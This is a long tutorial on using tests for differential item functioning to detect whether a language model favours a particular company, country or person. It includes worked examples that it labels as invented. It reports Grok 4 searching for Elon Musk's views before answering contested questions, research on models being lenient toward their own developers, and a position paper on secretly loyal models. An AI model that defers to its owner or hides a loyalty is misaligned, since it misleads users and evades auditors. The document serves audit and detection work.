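# Measuring a language model's bias toward one company, country or person with tests for differential item functioning

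## Item bias, and how the idea applies to a language model's treatment of one entity

A test question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people from two groups tend to answer it differently despite having the same level of whatever the test measures. Psychometricians, the statisticians who work on exams and questionnaires, check for DIF to find questions that put one group at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the test's purpose.

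A similar problem arises with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, when people ask them about companies, governments and politicians. A favourable answer about one company may reflect a bias toward that company or a tendency to answer favourably about everyone. A DIF test looks like a promising way to tell these apart because it compares only respondents who are alike on the trait being tested. How well it works, though, depends largely on what counts as a respondent, a group and a question when no one is taking an exam.

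### A cricket question in an arithmetic test

In an invented example, 100 pupils in each of two towns sit a twenty-question arithmetic test. One question, or item, asks for a cricketer's batting average. Children play cricket in Northtown but not in Southtown, so an examiner might suspect that the item is unfair to Southtown. Psychometricians would call Southtown the focal group, meaning the group of interest, and Northtown the reference group. Skill at arithmetic is the latent trait, which examiners want to measure but cannot observe directly. They instead use a matching score, usually each pupil's total on the other items. Here it sorts the pupils into high and low scorers.

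| | High scorers who get the cricket item right | Low scorers who get it right | All pupils who get it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, Northtown | 60 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 70 of 100 |
| Case 1, Southtown | 20 of 25 | 30 of 75 | 50 of 100 |
| Case 2, Northtown | 20 of 25 | 30 of 75 | 50 of 100 |
| Case 2, Southtown | 45 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 50 of 100 |

In case 1 the item shows no DIF, because 80% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers succeed in both towns. Southtown trails by 20 points only because Northtown has more pupils who are good at arithmetic. Psychometricians call a real difference of this kind impact. In case 2 the item does show DIF, because a strong pupil succeeds 80% of the time in Northtown and 60% in Southtown, and a weak pupil 40% and 20%. The towns still tie at 50% overall because Southtown has more strong pupils, so an examiner who looked only at the totals would pass the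 item.

So a raw gap doesn't prove that there is impact or DIF, and either can exist without a gap. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, a report for the American exam body Educational Testing Service, drew the same distinction and said the remedy is to compare the comparable. The tutorial *Checking Equity* (2017) describes real data from a biology test on which total scores differed significantly between the sexes although the items showed no bias.

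The formal definition follows from the example. An item is free of DIF when, at every level of the trait,

P(response | trait, group) = P(response | trait),

so that knowing a pupil's town adds nothing once the examiner knows the pupil's skill. *Consensus Among Differential Item Functioning Effect Size Measures* (2026) defines measurement bias as a violation of this equality. When the equality holds for every item, the test has measurement invariance.

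The penalty in case 2 is uniform because Southtown loses 20 points among strong and weak pupils alike. It is also constant in odds, since a Northtown pupil's odds of success are 8/3 times those of a Southtown pupil in the same band. If the cricket wording had confused only the weak pupils, the DIF would be non-uniform, because its size would depend on the level of the trait. *Extending the PROMIS item bank*, a study of a health questionnaire, describes the difference using curves that plot the chance of a given response against the trait. The two groups' curves run roughly parallel under uniform DIF and intersect under non-uniform DIF.

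The trait need not be a skill. In the workshop slides *Differential Item Functioning*, Halpin analyses eight questionnaire items on depression. On two of them, about going to one's room to cry and about restless walking, female respondents scored higher than male respondents with the same level of depression. This is a closer precedent for language models than arithmetic is, because neither a questionnaire on mood nor a question about whether a company behaved badly has right answers.

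A weakness of this method is that the matching score comes from other items, which may have DIF themselves. If five more of the arithmetic items were about cricket, Southtown's totals would be too low. The examiner would then match its pupils with less skilled children from Northtown, and the original cricket item would look fairer than it is. Halpin describes the problem as circular, because to test whether an item works the same way in both groups, the analyst must first assume that some other items, called anchor items, do. A common way to choose anchors is to test each item using all the others as anchors, drop any flagged items from the anchors, and test again with the reduced set. In the depression data, the second pass flagged the same two items, though the evidence against the restlessness item weakened (its p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.013). Halpin regards every existing strategy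 for choosing anchors as flawed.

If all twenty items were about cricket, and the wording made each one harder for Southtown's pupils by the same amount, the analysis would detect no DIF. Southtown's pupils would simply appear to be worse at arithmetic. DIF is always measured relative to the anchor items, so a bias that affects every item equally looks like a difference in the trait.

### Why anyone wants this for language models

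OpenAI and Anthropic have both published commitments to even-handedness. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins by stating that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, also forbids the assistant to steer users toward an agenda of its own, and counts selective emphasis and omission as steering. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic commits to giving opposing political views equal depth and quality of analysis. *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith set out the values Anthropic intends for Claude, asks the model to be careful about legal or reputational harm that its own actions could cause the company, but not to give Anthropic's interests special weight when deciding how to help people.

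Most of these promises concern the balance between political camps. A model could meet them fully and still treat the company that built it leniently. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports evidence that models from four of seven developers are more lenient about their own makers' controversies. The paper also compares the developers' public commitments and finds them uneven. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes its model Grok as "maximally truth-seeking". The Chinese developer DeepSeek acknowledges bias as a general issue, but the paper found no statement from it on conflicts of interest. It found no statement from Google or Alibaba about conflicts of interest or manipulation by their models.

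In July 2025, just after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering contested questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, tested this from his own paid account by asking which side the model supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanding a one-word answer. The visible reasoning trace showed a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and the model answered "Israel". The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reported similar searches on abortion and US immigration.

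Grok's system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, did not direct it to do this. The relevant line called for sources representing all parties. Willison guessed that the model had connected the facts that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July. It said that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that as an AI it had none, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis.

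The Grok case also shows that a model can favour an actor by deferring to its opinions as well as by speaking well of it. Grok deferred to Musk's opinions, and a test made of questions about Musk's conduct might have missed this completely. To detect it, a test would need items on political questions where Musk's position is known, and a score for how close each answer comes to that position.

Grok's searches were visible to anyone who opened the trace, but a model whose leanings somebody has hidden is a harder case. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without operators, auditors or users knowing of the loyalty. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive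 at an AI company. The paper contrasts this with overt loyalties, such as a directive in a published specification, which market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to correct. The term implies that someone instilled the loyalty on purpose, so the Grok episode doesn't qualify if xAI's account is right. The paper still cites what looks like the same episode as a warning.

A DIF test cannot establish that a bias is deliberate. At most, it could provide evidence that a model treats one entity in a way that other explanations don't account for. But the position paper argues that a secret loyalty's specific target gives defenders a starting point, and a DIF test needs a named target so that the analyst knows which items to examine.

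### Where a favourable answer can come from

An entity here is any named actor a model may be asked about, such as a company, country, party or politician. Targeted favouritism is treatment of one entity that is better than expected from the model's general leniency, the item's content and the entity's common reputation. It is a residual, so measuring it requires accounting for everything else that could make an answer favourable.

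One answer collected by Finke and Casper serves as an illustration. They gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 a blog post about a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to sort out a billing problem, and asked how the reader should change their dealings with the company. The model advised no significant change and called the delay a matter of service quality. They chose this example because it was unusually favourable. Even so, it has at least six possible sources:

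- The model's leniency. Claude Opus 4.7 may be mild about every company's failings.
- The item. A slow billing department is a small grievance, and a sensible adviser might shrug at it whoever the company was.
- The entity's common reputation. If the text on which all developers train their models speaks well of Anthropic, then everybody's models will tend to go easy on it.
- The wording of the prompt. This one demanded a single position without hedging, which forces a model off the fence in one direction or the other.
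- Chance. Models choose their words partly at random, and another run might have produced a sterner reply.
- Targeted favouritism toward Anthropic.

Attitude noise is variation in a model's expressed attitude that is not tied to any one entity. It comes from the wording of the question, the required answer format and chance, and it can be large. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok 4 gave a long reply with a comparison table instead of the one-word answer the prompt demanded. Another user who sent the original question got "Palestine", after the model searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's. OpenAI asked its models about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five phrasings each, from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted phrasings and showed moderate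 bias on the charged ones. Anthropic warns that its scores may vary between runs somewhat more than the published confidence intervals suggest.

If the sources simply add up, a score for how favourable an answer is breaks down as follows:

score = leniency of the model + pull of the item + reputation of the entity + targeted favouritism + attitude noise.

Adding the effects together is a simplification, and real scores may not follow it. For example, a model that already gives nearly every company top marks has no room to favour one with a higher score. The sum still shows what a test design has to do. Repeating the test over many runs and wordings reduces the noise, but it does not reduce the effects of leniency, item and reputation, which an analyst has to remove by comparison.

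### Two ways to map the test onto a model

The arithmetic test had pupils, towns and questions. With language models, the analyst must decide what corresponds to each of these, and there are two main options.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Test-taker | A model | One run of a model, or one prompt wording |
| Group | The developer that made the model | The entity named in the item |
| Items | Stories or questions about different entities | Questions that are identical except for the name |
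| Focal group | Models from the developer under examination | Runs or wordings with the name of the entity under examination |
| Reference group | Models from other developers | The same runs or wordings with another name |
| Latent trait | The model's general favourability | General favourability in that run or under that wording |
| Anchor items | Stories about entities to which no developer in the study has ties | Questions that name neither entity |
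| Meaning of DIF | A developer's models treat a story more kindly than equally lenient models from elsewhere do | The name changes the answer to one item by more than it changes the anchors |
| Main rival explanation | Something else that one developer's models have in common | The entity's common reputation |

Design A follows the school example, with models in place of pupils and developers in place of towns. A story about Anthropic corresponds to the cricket question, since Anthropic's models may have an advantage on it that is unrelated to their general leniency. Matching controls for that leniency. Every model reads the same story about the same company, so the story and the company's reputation affect both groups alike and cancel out. Finke and Casper collected data this way, having 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories under 25 prompt templates. The drawback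 is the small number of test-takers, since their plan called for three models from each company. Any one focal group therefore has three members, where a school would have hundreds of pupils.

Design B has no such shortage, because an analyst can run a model as often as the budget allows. It is also closer to an experiment, because the analyst chooses which name goes into a question and can put both names into the same wording, whereas a pupil's home town is fixed. Anthropic's political test is similar. It sends a model 1,350 pairs of requests on the same topics from opposing political perspectives and checks whether both get equally good help. However, it swaps viewpoints rather than names and does not match on a latent trait.

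Design B has two difficulties. The first is the problem of the all-cricket test, which recurs if every item in a run names the entity. If the model favours the entity evenly across all the items, the matching score rises along with the score on the studied item, and the analysis shows impact but no DIF. The anchor items therefore have to leave the entity out. The second difficulty is that the two names may have different reputations. If a model rates a respected charity above a convicted fraudster in otherwise identical stories, the difference is real but hardly favouritism. The usual remedy is to run the same swap on models from other developers and take the double difference, which is the gap between the two names in one model minus the same gap in the others. If one developer's model scores a company 12 points above its rival and other developers' models score it 9 points above, reputation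 can account for the 9 points, which leaves 3 to explain.

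## Comparing matched responses: Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression

To calculate a double difference, the analyst needs to estimate how much better each model treats one company than another, after adjusting for the model's general leniency. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure is a common way to do this. The analyst sorts the responses into bands by matching score, compares the two companies within each band, and averages the comparisons. Logistic regression gives a similar estimate using an equation instead of bands, and it can detect some kinds of favouritism that the Mantel-Haenszel procedure misses.

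### From lung cancer to exam questions

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure comes from cancer research. In *Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease*, Mantel and Haenszel (1959) dealt with studies that compare the past habits of patients and healthy controls. If older people smoke more and also fall ill more, such a study will make smoking look more harmful than it is. To prevent this, they split the subjects into age bands, compared patients only with controls from the same band, and averaged the results. In data on certain lung cancers in women, they estimated that those who smoked more than a pack a day had 9.7 times the risk of non-smokers after controlling for age, and 9.9 times after controlling for coffee drinking as well.

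*Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986), a report for Educational Testing Service (ETS), discussed the method as a way to study item bias. A correct answer replaces the disease, the pupil's group replaces smoking, and the matching score replaces age. In Design B, where the test-takers are runs of one model, a favourable verdict replaces the correct answer, and the company named in the question replaces the pupil's group.

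### A worked example

Suppose an analyst suspects that a model is too lenient towards company X. The studied item is an allegation that a company hid a product defect, and the model must rule for or against the company. The allegation names X in 250 runs and a comparison company in another 250. In each run, the model first rules on ten anchor stories that mention neither company. The number of favourable rulings on these stories is the run's matching score, which the analyst uses to divide the runs into low (0 to 3), middle (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10) bands. More of the X runs fall in the high band because they happened to use gently worded prompts more often. All the figures are invented.

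| Leniency band | Comparison company, favourable/unfavourable | Company X, favourable/unfavourable | Odds ratio for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20/80 | 20/30 | 2.67 |
| Middle | 50/50 | 70/30 | 2.33 |
| High | 40/10 | 90/10 | 2.25 |
| All runs together | 110/140 | 180/70 | 3.27 |

Odds are the number of favourable verdicts divided by the number of unfavourable ones. Across all runs, the odds are 180/70, or 2.57, for X and 110/140, or 0.79, for the comparison company. Dividing the first by the second gives a crude odds ratio of 3.27. The ratio is lower within the bands, where the runs are about equally lenient.

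To combine the bands, let A and B be the comparison company's favourable and unfavourable verdicts in a band, C and D the same counts for X, and T the band's total. The common odds ratio is

alpha = sum of (A × D / T) ÷ sum of (B × C / T),

with both sums running over the bands. The low band contributes 20 × 30 / 150 = 4 to the first sum and 80 × 20 / 150 = 10.67 to the second. The middle band adds 7.5 and 17.5, and the high band 2.67 and 6. Alpha is therefore 14.17 / 34.17, or 0.415. By convention it compares the reference group with the focal group, so a value below 1 means that X does better. Turned upside down, it gives a matched odds ratio of 2.41 for X.

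The formula allows the odds ratio to differ from band to band. Mantel and Haenszel thought it was usually untenable to assume a constant ratio, and they offered their formula as a weighted average that gives more weight to bands with many subjects from both groups. A band with runs for only one of the companies adds nothing to either sum.

The analyst then uses a chi-square test to check whether chance could explain the gap. If the name made no difference, X would get its proportional share of the favourable verdicts in each band. X has a third of the runs in the low band, so its share of the 40 favourable verdicts there is 13.3. Its shares in the middle and high bands are 60 and 86.7, which makes 160 in all. X actually received 180. The statistic is

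chi-square = (|180 − 160| − 0.5)² / 22.5 = 16.9.

The 0.5 is a small correction for working with whole numbers, and 22.5 is the variance that chance alone would give X's total. Each band's part of that variance is the product of four counts (runs for one company, runs for the other, favourable verdicts and unfavourable verdicts) divided by T²(T − 1). If the 500 verdicts are independent, chance would produce a chi-square this large about 4 times in 100,000. Repeated runs of one model often aren't independent.

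### What matching removes and what it leaves

The odds ratio falls from 3.27 to 2.41 because matching removes the advantage X gained from gentler prompts. The size of that advantage is clearer in percentage points. X received favourable verdicts in 72% of its runs and the comparison company in 44%, a gap of 28 points. If both companies had the same mix of low, middle and high runs, the figures would be 67% and 50%, a gap of 17 points, so the prompts account for about 11 of the 28 points.

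The odds ratios are a poor guide here because the ratio for pooled data need not be an average of the subgroup ratios. Mantel and Haenszel gave an extreme example in which a factor multiplies the odds by about 5 in each of two subgroups, raising a percentage from 1 to 5 in one and from 95 to 99 in the other. Pooling equal numbers from both subgroups gives 48% against 52%, an odds ratio close to 1. A crude ratio can therefore differ from a matched one even when the two groups are equally lenient.

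One possible cause of the remaining 2.41 is leniency that the matching didn't remove. The high band covers scores from 7 to 10, and the X runs in it may average closer to 10 than the others. Mantel and Haenszel described the same problem with age. Within a single age band, patients with some cancers are older on average than the general population because the risk rises with age. Narrower bands reduce the problem but leave fewer runs in each.

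The odds ratio of 2.41 also still reflects the companies' common reputations. To adjust for them, the analyst takes the double difference, which for odds ratios means dividing instead of subtracting. If models from other developers gave X a matched odds ratio of 1.8 over the same rival, the double difference would be 2.41 / 1.8, or 1.34.

Matching can also remove part of the effect under study if the name influences the matching score. In the example it cannot, because the model rules on the anchor stories before it reads the allegation. If the anchors came afterwards, and reading about X made the model more lenient for the rest of the conversation, that favouritism would raise the matching scores of the X runs.

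It is better to avoid the imbalance by putting both names into every wording. Each wording can then be its own band, with one verdict for each company. Mantel and Haenszel noted that their procedure covers matched pairs like these as a special case. Wordings that produce the same verdict for both companies don't affect the odds ratio, which is the number of wordings where only X gets a favourable verdict divided by the number where only the comparison company does. If those numbers were 60 and 25, the ratio would be 60/25, or 2.4.

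### How large a difference matters

ETS converts alpha to a scale called delta, on which zero means no DIF and equal biases in opposite directions have equal size:

delta = −2.35 × ln(alpha).

For company X, delta is −2.35 × ln(0.415), or about 2.07. A positive value favours the focal group. *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* (Henninger, Debelak and Strobl, 2022) describes the three categories ETS uses to classify the result, with a 5% significance level. The last column converts the boundaries back into odds ratios.

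| Category | Rule | Odds ratio at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | Delta is 1 or less in absolute size, or not significantly different from 0 | 1.53 |
| B, medium | Neither A nor C | |
| C, large | Delta is at least 1.5 in absolute size and significantly greater than 1 | 1.89 |

For a company that would otherwise get a favourable verdict half the time, the boundary at a delta of 1 means a rise to about 60%, and the boundary at 1.5 means a rise to about 65%. ETS set these boundaries for exam questions, so an analyst who uses them for verdicts on companies needs a separate argument that they mark differences worth caring about. Mantel and Haenszel suggested that an investigator might ignore any increase in risk below 50%, on the assumption that extraneous factors alone would not produce a larger one. The boundary of category A is close to that threshold.

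The verdicts on X belong in category C. Delta has a standard error of about 0.50, and the test of whether it exceeds 1 gives a p-value of about 0.02. With half as many verdicts in the same proportions, delta would still be 2.07, but that p-value would rise to about 0.06 and the item would drop to category B. The double requirement makes category C hard to reach. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the C rule often has low detection rates even in large samples. An audit that finds no items in category C therefore does not show that the model is even-handed.

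A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. Briggs's course chapter *Differential Item Functioning*, which he wrote with the AI tool Claude Code, applies the procedure to a 31-item mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male pupils. After matching, eight items showed a statistically significant difference between the sexes, but only three reached category B and none reached C. Trivially small differences will often be significant in tests of language models too, because anyone can run a model thousands of times.

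### Logistic regression

Three bands describe leniency only crudely. Logistic regression uses the matching score itself to predict the log odds of a favourable verdict. The analyst fits three models to each item, each adding a term to the one before. The variable "group" is 1 for runs that name X and 0 for runs that name the comparison company.

- Model 1: log-odds = b0 + b1 × score
- Model 2: log-odds = b0 + b1 × score + b2 × group
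- Model 3: log-odds = b0 + b1 × score + b2 × group + b3 × score × group

Model 1 includes only leniency. Model 2 adds a shift in the log-odds for the name, b2, which is the same at every level of leniency. If model 2 fits significantly better than model 1, the item has uniform DIF. Model 3 allows the shift to grow, shrink or reverse as leniency rises, and a significant improvement over model 2 points to non-uniform DIF. Each of these comparisons uses a chi-square test with one degree of freedom. To test for either kind of DIF with a single test, an analyst can compare model 3 with model 1, using two degrees of freedom.

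For the verdicts on X, with the bands scored −1, 0 and 1, b2 is 0.88, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.41, the same as the Mantel-Haenszel result. The chi-square is about 17.6 in the test for uniform DIF and about 0.1 in the test for non-uniform DIF, so the name helps X by about the same factor in harsh and lenient runs.

Here too, analysts set a threshold for size, often based on how much McFadden's pseudo-R² rises when the group terms are added. This statistic starts at 0 and measures how much better a model predicts the verdicts than a model with no predictors. In *Differential Item Functioning by Language for PROMIS Physical Function*, a comparison of English, German and Dutch versions of a health questionnaire, Schalet, Kaat and colleagues describe a rise of 0.02 as the conventional threshold in that field. They also simulated 1,000 datasets without DIF to find suitable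 thresholds for their own data. For company X the rise is about 0.026, enough for a flag.

The 0.02 threshold for pseudo-R² does not always agree with the ETS categories. On item 20 of the mathematics test in Briggs, male pupils' odds of success were 1.86 times those of female pupils with similar scores. Delta was −1.45, just short of the size required for category C, but pseudo-R² rose by only about 0.012, which the threshold would class as negligible. An analyst should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results. The analyst can also avoid the disagreement by converting b2 to delta with an equation from Monahan, McHorney and colleagues (2007).

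A size threshold can make the analyst miss real DIF, whichever measure they pick. In simulations by Jodoin and Gierl (2001), adding a threshold to logistic regression substantially reduced false alarms in large samples but also reduced the power to find real DIF.

### Favouritism that changes sign

Suppose the model has something like a stock answer about company X, which varies less with the prompt than its answers about other companies do. Harsh prompts then make it less harsh about X than about the comparison company, and gentle prompts make it less gentle. An invented case with 100 runs in each cell looks like this:

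| Leniency band | Comparison company, favourable/unfavourable | Company X, favourable/unfavourable | Odds ratio for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20/80 | 40/60 | 2.67 |
| High | 80/20 | 60/40 | 0.375 |

Each company receives 100 favourable verdicts out of 200. X gets 10 more than expected in the low band and 10 fewer in the high band, so the deviations cancel. Alpha is exactly 1, delta is 0, and the Mantel-Haenszel test detects no DIF, although the name shifts the favourable rate by 20 percentage points in each band, in opposite directions. Collecting more runs would not help. Logistic regression detects the pattern through b3, with a chi-square of about 19 for non-uniform DIF.

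This is a known limit of the procedure. Mantel and Haenszel recommended their test for associations that run in a consistent direction across the subgroups. *Introduction to differential item functioning*, in the manual for the statistics program Stata, describes it as formally a test of uniform DIF that can sometimes detect non-uniform DIF. The test would detect the non-uniform DIF here if the low band held many more runs than the high band, because the two effects would no longer cancel.

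Simulations support this. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (Rogers and Swaminathan, 1993) found logistic regression more powerful for non-uniform DIF and equally powerful for uniform DIF. *Identification of items that show nonuniform DIF* (Narayanan and Swaminathan, 1996) studied 384 conditions and found the Mantel-Haenszel procedure "not very effective" when the advantage switched from one group to the other.

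Logistic regression has its own weaknesses, though. In the 1996 study it produced more false alarms than it should have, while the Mantel-Haenszel procedure stayed within the expected limits. In the 1993 study its test statistic did not behave as expected on items that were both very difficult and highly discriminating. For a language model, such an item would be an allegation so grave that the model excuses it only in its most lenient runs. Simulated exams cannot show whether either method keeps false alarms in check on real chatbot data.

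An easy precaution is to print the odds ratio for each band beside the average, as in the tables above. The analyst can also use the Breslow-Day test to check whether the odds ratios differ between bands by more than expected by chance.

A reversal is harder to interpret than a uniform effect. In the invented case, the model does not favour X on average, so someone could fairly say that it shows no favouritism. But if the chatbot's usual instructions make it strict, nearly everyone who asks will get responses in the low band, where X does better than its rival.

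### Ratings from 1 to 5

Both methods so far need a verdict with two possible values. Many studies instead ask a model for a rating, say from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). The analyst could call 4 and 5 favourable and everything else unfavourable, but this can hide a real difference. Here are invented ratings from a single leniency band, with 100 runs for each company:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
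|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison company | 40 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Company X | 10 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 25 |

Each company gets a 4 or 5 in 30 runs, so the odds ratio at that cut is 1, but the average rating is 2.95 for X and 2.45 for its rival.

A test that Mantel published in 1963 uses the ratings themselves. The analyst adds up X's ratings in each band and compares the sum with the sum expected if the name made no difference. In this band the sum is 295, the expected sum is 270 and the variance is 96, so the chi-square is 25² / 96, or 6.5, with a p-value of about 0.01. With several bands, the analyst adds up the differences and the variances across bands, then squares the total difference and divides it by the total variance. Zwick, Donoghue and Grima (1993) considered the test promising for items with more than two possible scores in *Assessment of Differential Item Functioning for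 Performance Tasks*. The test treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and it detects only differences in the average. If the model gave X more 1s and more 5s but the same average, the analyst would need a version that compares the whole distribution of ratings.

Ordinal logistic regression extends the method to ratings. It predicts the odds of a rating of at least 2, at least 3, at least 4 and 5, with a separate intercept for each of these cuts. The same three nested models and their tests still apply. In its usual form, the method assumes that the name multiplies the odds by the same factor at every cut. The ratings in the table violate this assumption badly, because the odds ratio for X is 6 at the first cut, 1 at the next two and 6.3 at the last. The model would fit a single odds ratio somewhere in between, so an analyst should check the odds ratio at each cut before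 trusting the coefficient.

Free software is available for all of this. One option is difR, an add-on to the statistics program R. Its 2025 manual, *Collection of Methods to Detect Dichotomous, Polytomous, and Continuous Differential Item Functioning*, by Magis, Beland and colleagues, lists Mantel's test, ordinal logistic regression and a common odds ratio for ratings, which measures the size of the effect over all the cuts. The package also includes ordinary linear regression for continuous scores, which would suit a model that marks companies out of 100.

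### Purifying the matching score

Psychometricians call dropping flagged items from the matching score and testing again purification, or refinement. Henninger and colleagues distinguish two-step purification, in which the analyst does this once, from iterative purification, in which the analyst repeats it until two successive rounds flag the same items or a set number of rounds have passed. Both versions find more DIF than testing with an unpurified score, and the iterative version has its largest advantage when many items are biased.

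Zwick concluded in her 2012 review that refinement improves detection when most of the DIF favours one group but can reduce it when the biases balance. Balanced biases largely cancel in the total score, so dropping items bases the score on fewer items without making it fairer. She still recommends refinement when the analyst knows nothing about the likely pattern of DIF.

Purification can also remove the fair items and keep the biased ones. Suppose an analyst ignores the advice to keep the entity out of the anchors, and all ten items name company X. The model raises the log-odds of a favourable verdict for X by 1 on eight items and treats X fairly on the other two. The total score includes this favouritism, so the analysis measures each item against an average lift of 0.8. If the items are otherwise alike, the eight favoured items will appear to help X by only about 0.2, a delta of 0.47,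 which puts them in category A. The two fair items will appear to penalise X by about 0.8, a delta of −1.88, which puts them in category C. The analyst then removes the two fair items from the score, and in the next round the eight favoured items appear unbiased.

Purification has fewer items to remove when the anchors mention neither company, but it can still be useful. A story about one of X's suppliers or a lawsuit against its main competitor might bring out the model's attitude to X without mentioning it. If the model answers such an item after reading about X, the answers could differ between the X runs and the others.

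Analysts disagree about whether the studied item should count toward its own matching score. Magis and colleagues offer a "rest score" that leaves the item out so that it cannot contaminate the score. Henninger and colleagues keep it in, even if it was flagged in an earlier round. Holland and Thayer gave a theoretical reason for keeping it, which Zwick (1989) recounts in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?* They proved that under the Rasch model, a simple equation linking ability and difficulty to the chance of a correct answer, a fair item satisfies the Mantel-Haenszel definition of no DIF if the score includes that item. If the score leaves it out, members of the group with the higher average tend to be slightly higher on the trait even within a band, so the item appears to favour them. The worked example left the allegation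 out of the score, and the X runs were more lenient, so any error from this source would make 2.41 too high.

Another approach is to keep the flagged items but treat each one as a separate item for each group. *Assessing the effect of child’s gender on their father–mother perception*, a study of a questionnaire on children's quality of life, used the program lordif to do this. The program estimates each respondent's level of the trait from all the answers and runs the nested ordinal regressions with that estimate as the matching variable. It then splits every flagged item into one version for each group and estimates the trait again. It repeats these steps until two consecutive rounds flag the same items. This method uses every answer, which matters when a run contains only ten items, but the analyst has to accept a statistical model of how the trait produces the answers.

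## Item response models and multigroup factor analysis

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure and logistic regression treat a run's matching score as if it were the run's leniency. But ten rulings measure leniency only roughly, and some stories are better indicators of it than others. Item response models and factor models treat leniency as an unknown quantity, which the analyst estimates together with the properties of each item. They can have separate parameters for general favour toward a company and for favour on a single question. To tell the two apart, the analyst still has to assume something about which items are unbiased, or how many are.

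### Difficulty and discrimination when the trait is favourability

An item response model describes each item by a curve that links the latent trait, written θ, to the chance of a favourable verdict. The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model:

log-odds of a favourable verdict = θ − b.

Psychometricians call b the item's difficulty because, in an exam, it is the ability at which a pupil has a 50% chance of answering correctly. When the trait is favourability, b is the level of favourability at which a chatbot is as likely to excuse the company as to condemn it. A grave allegation has a higher b than a trivial one.

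The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds a second property, the item's discrimination, a:

log-odds of a favourable verdict = a × (θ − b).

Discrimination has nothing to do with prejudice here. It measures how sharply the verdict depends on leniency. If a is near 0, harsh and lenient runs give much the same verdict, perhaps because the facts settle the matter, and the item reveals little about leniency. Analysts usually set the scale so that θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference group. Here are two invented allegations:

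| Leniency of the run (θ) | Late deliveries (a = 1, b = −1) | Hidden product defect (a = 1.5, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% favourable | 5% favourable |
| 0 | 73% | 18% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 82% |

In these terms, uniform DIF is a difference between groups in b, and non-uniform DIF is a difference in a. If the defect allegation had a difficulty of 0.4 when it named company X, an average run would excuse X 35% of the time instead of 18%. The odds of excusing X would be about 2.5 times as high at every level of leniency.

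The choice between the two equations also affects matching. Holland and Thayer's proof about the total score relied on the Rasch model, under which the total contains all the information about θ in the answers. Wallin and Huang (2026) point out in the review *Differential Item Functioning* that this no longer holds under the 2PL, where some verdicts should count for more than others.

For ratings, analysts often use the graded response model. It applies the 2PL to each cut in the scale:

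log-odds of a rating of at least c = a × (θ − b_c).

Each item has one discrimination and a separate threshold for each step up the scale. In the depression data that Halpin analysed, the item "feels sad or depressed" has a discrimination of 1.61 and thresholds of −1.62, −0.01 and 1.58. A respondent with average depression therefore has about a 7% chance of answering "never", 43% for "rarely", 43% for "sometimes" and 7% for "almost always".

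All these models assume local independence, which means that a respondent's answers are related only through θ. A chatbot that rules on ten stories in one conversation may violate this assumption by keeping its later rulings consistent with its earlier ones. Separate conversations avoid this problem, but then the answers in a run need some other common cause, such as a shared system prompt, or the run has no leniency of its own to estimate.

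### The likelihood-ratio test

To test an item for DIF, an analyst can fit the 2PL to both groups at once and ask whether the item needs different parameters in each. Halpin describes the steps:

1. Fit the model with every item's a and b equal across the groups. Fix the mean and standard deviation of θ in the reference group, but estimate them in the focal group, so that a real difference in leniency does not look like DIF.
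2. Let the studied item have its own a and b in each group, keep the other items equal, and fit the model again.
3. Double the improvement in the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits, and compare the result with a chi-square distribution. The degrees of freedom are the number of parameters freed.

Suppose the log-likelihood is −3,012.4 when the defect allegation has the same parameters for both companies and −3,003.9 when it has different ones. The test statistic is twice the difference, or 17.0. With two freed parameters, a value this large would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 tests if the parameters were really the same. Letting only b differ between the companies gives a test for uniform DIF.

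Each depression item has four possible answers, so freeing one item adds four parameters, and the chi-square threshold at the 5% level is 9.5. The two flagged items, on crying and restless walking, had chi-squares of 31.4 and 17.2, and none of the other six exceeded 7.4. The test shows neither the direction nor the size of a bias, so Halpin then fitted a model in which the two flagged items could differ between the sexes. This also changed the estimated gap in depression between the sexes. In an audit, a few biased items could similarly distort an estimate of how lenient the chatbot is toward a company in general.

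### Comparing difficulties after anchoring

Another approach is to fit the 2PL separately in each group and compare the studied item's two difficulties. Lord's test divides the gap between them by its standard error. Separate fits put the difficulties on different scales, so they must be converted to a common scale before they are compared.

Suppose the runs that name X happen to be 0.5 more lenient on average because they used gentler prompts. If the analyst sets the average leniency to 0 in both groups, every item looks 0.5 easier in the X runs:

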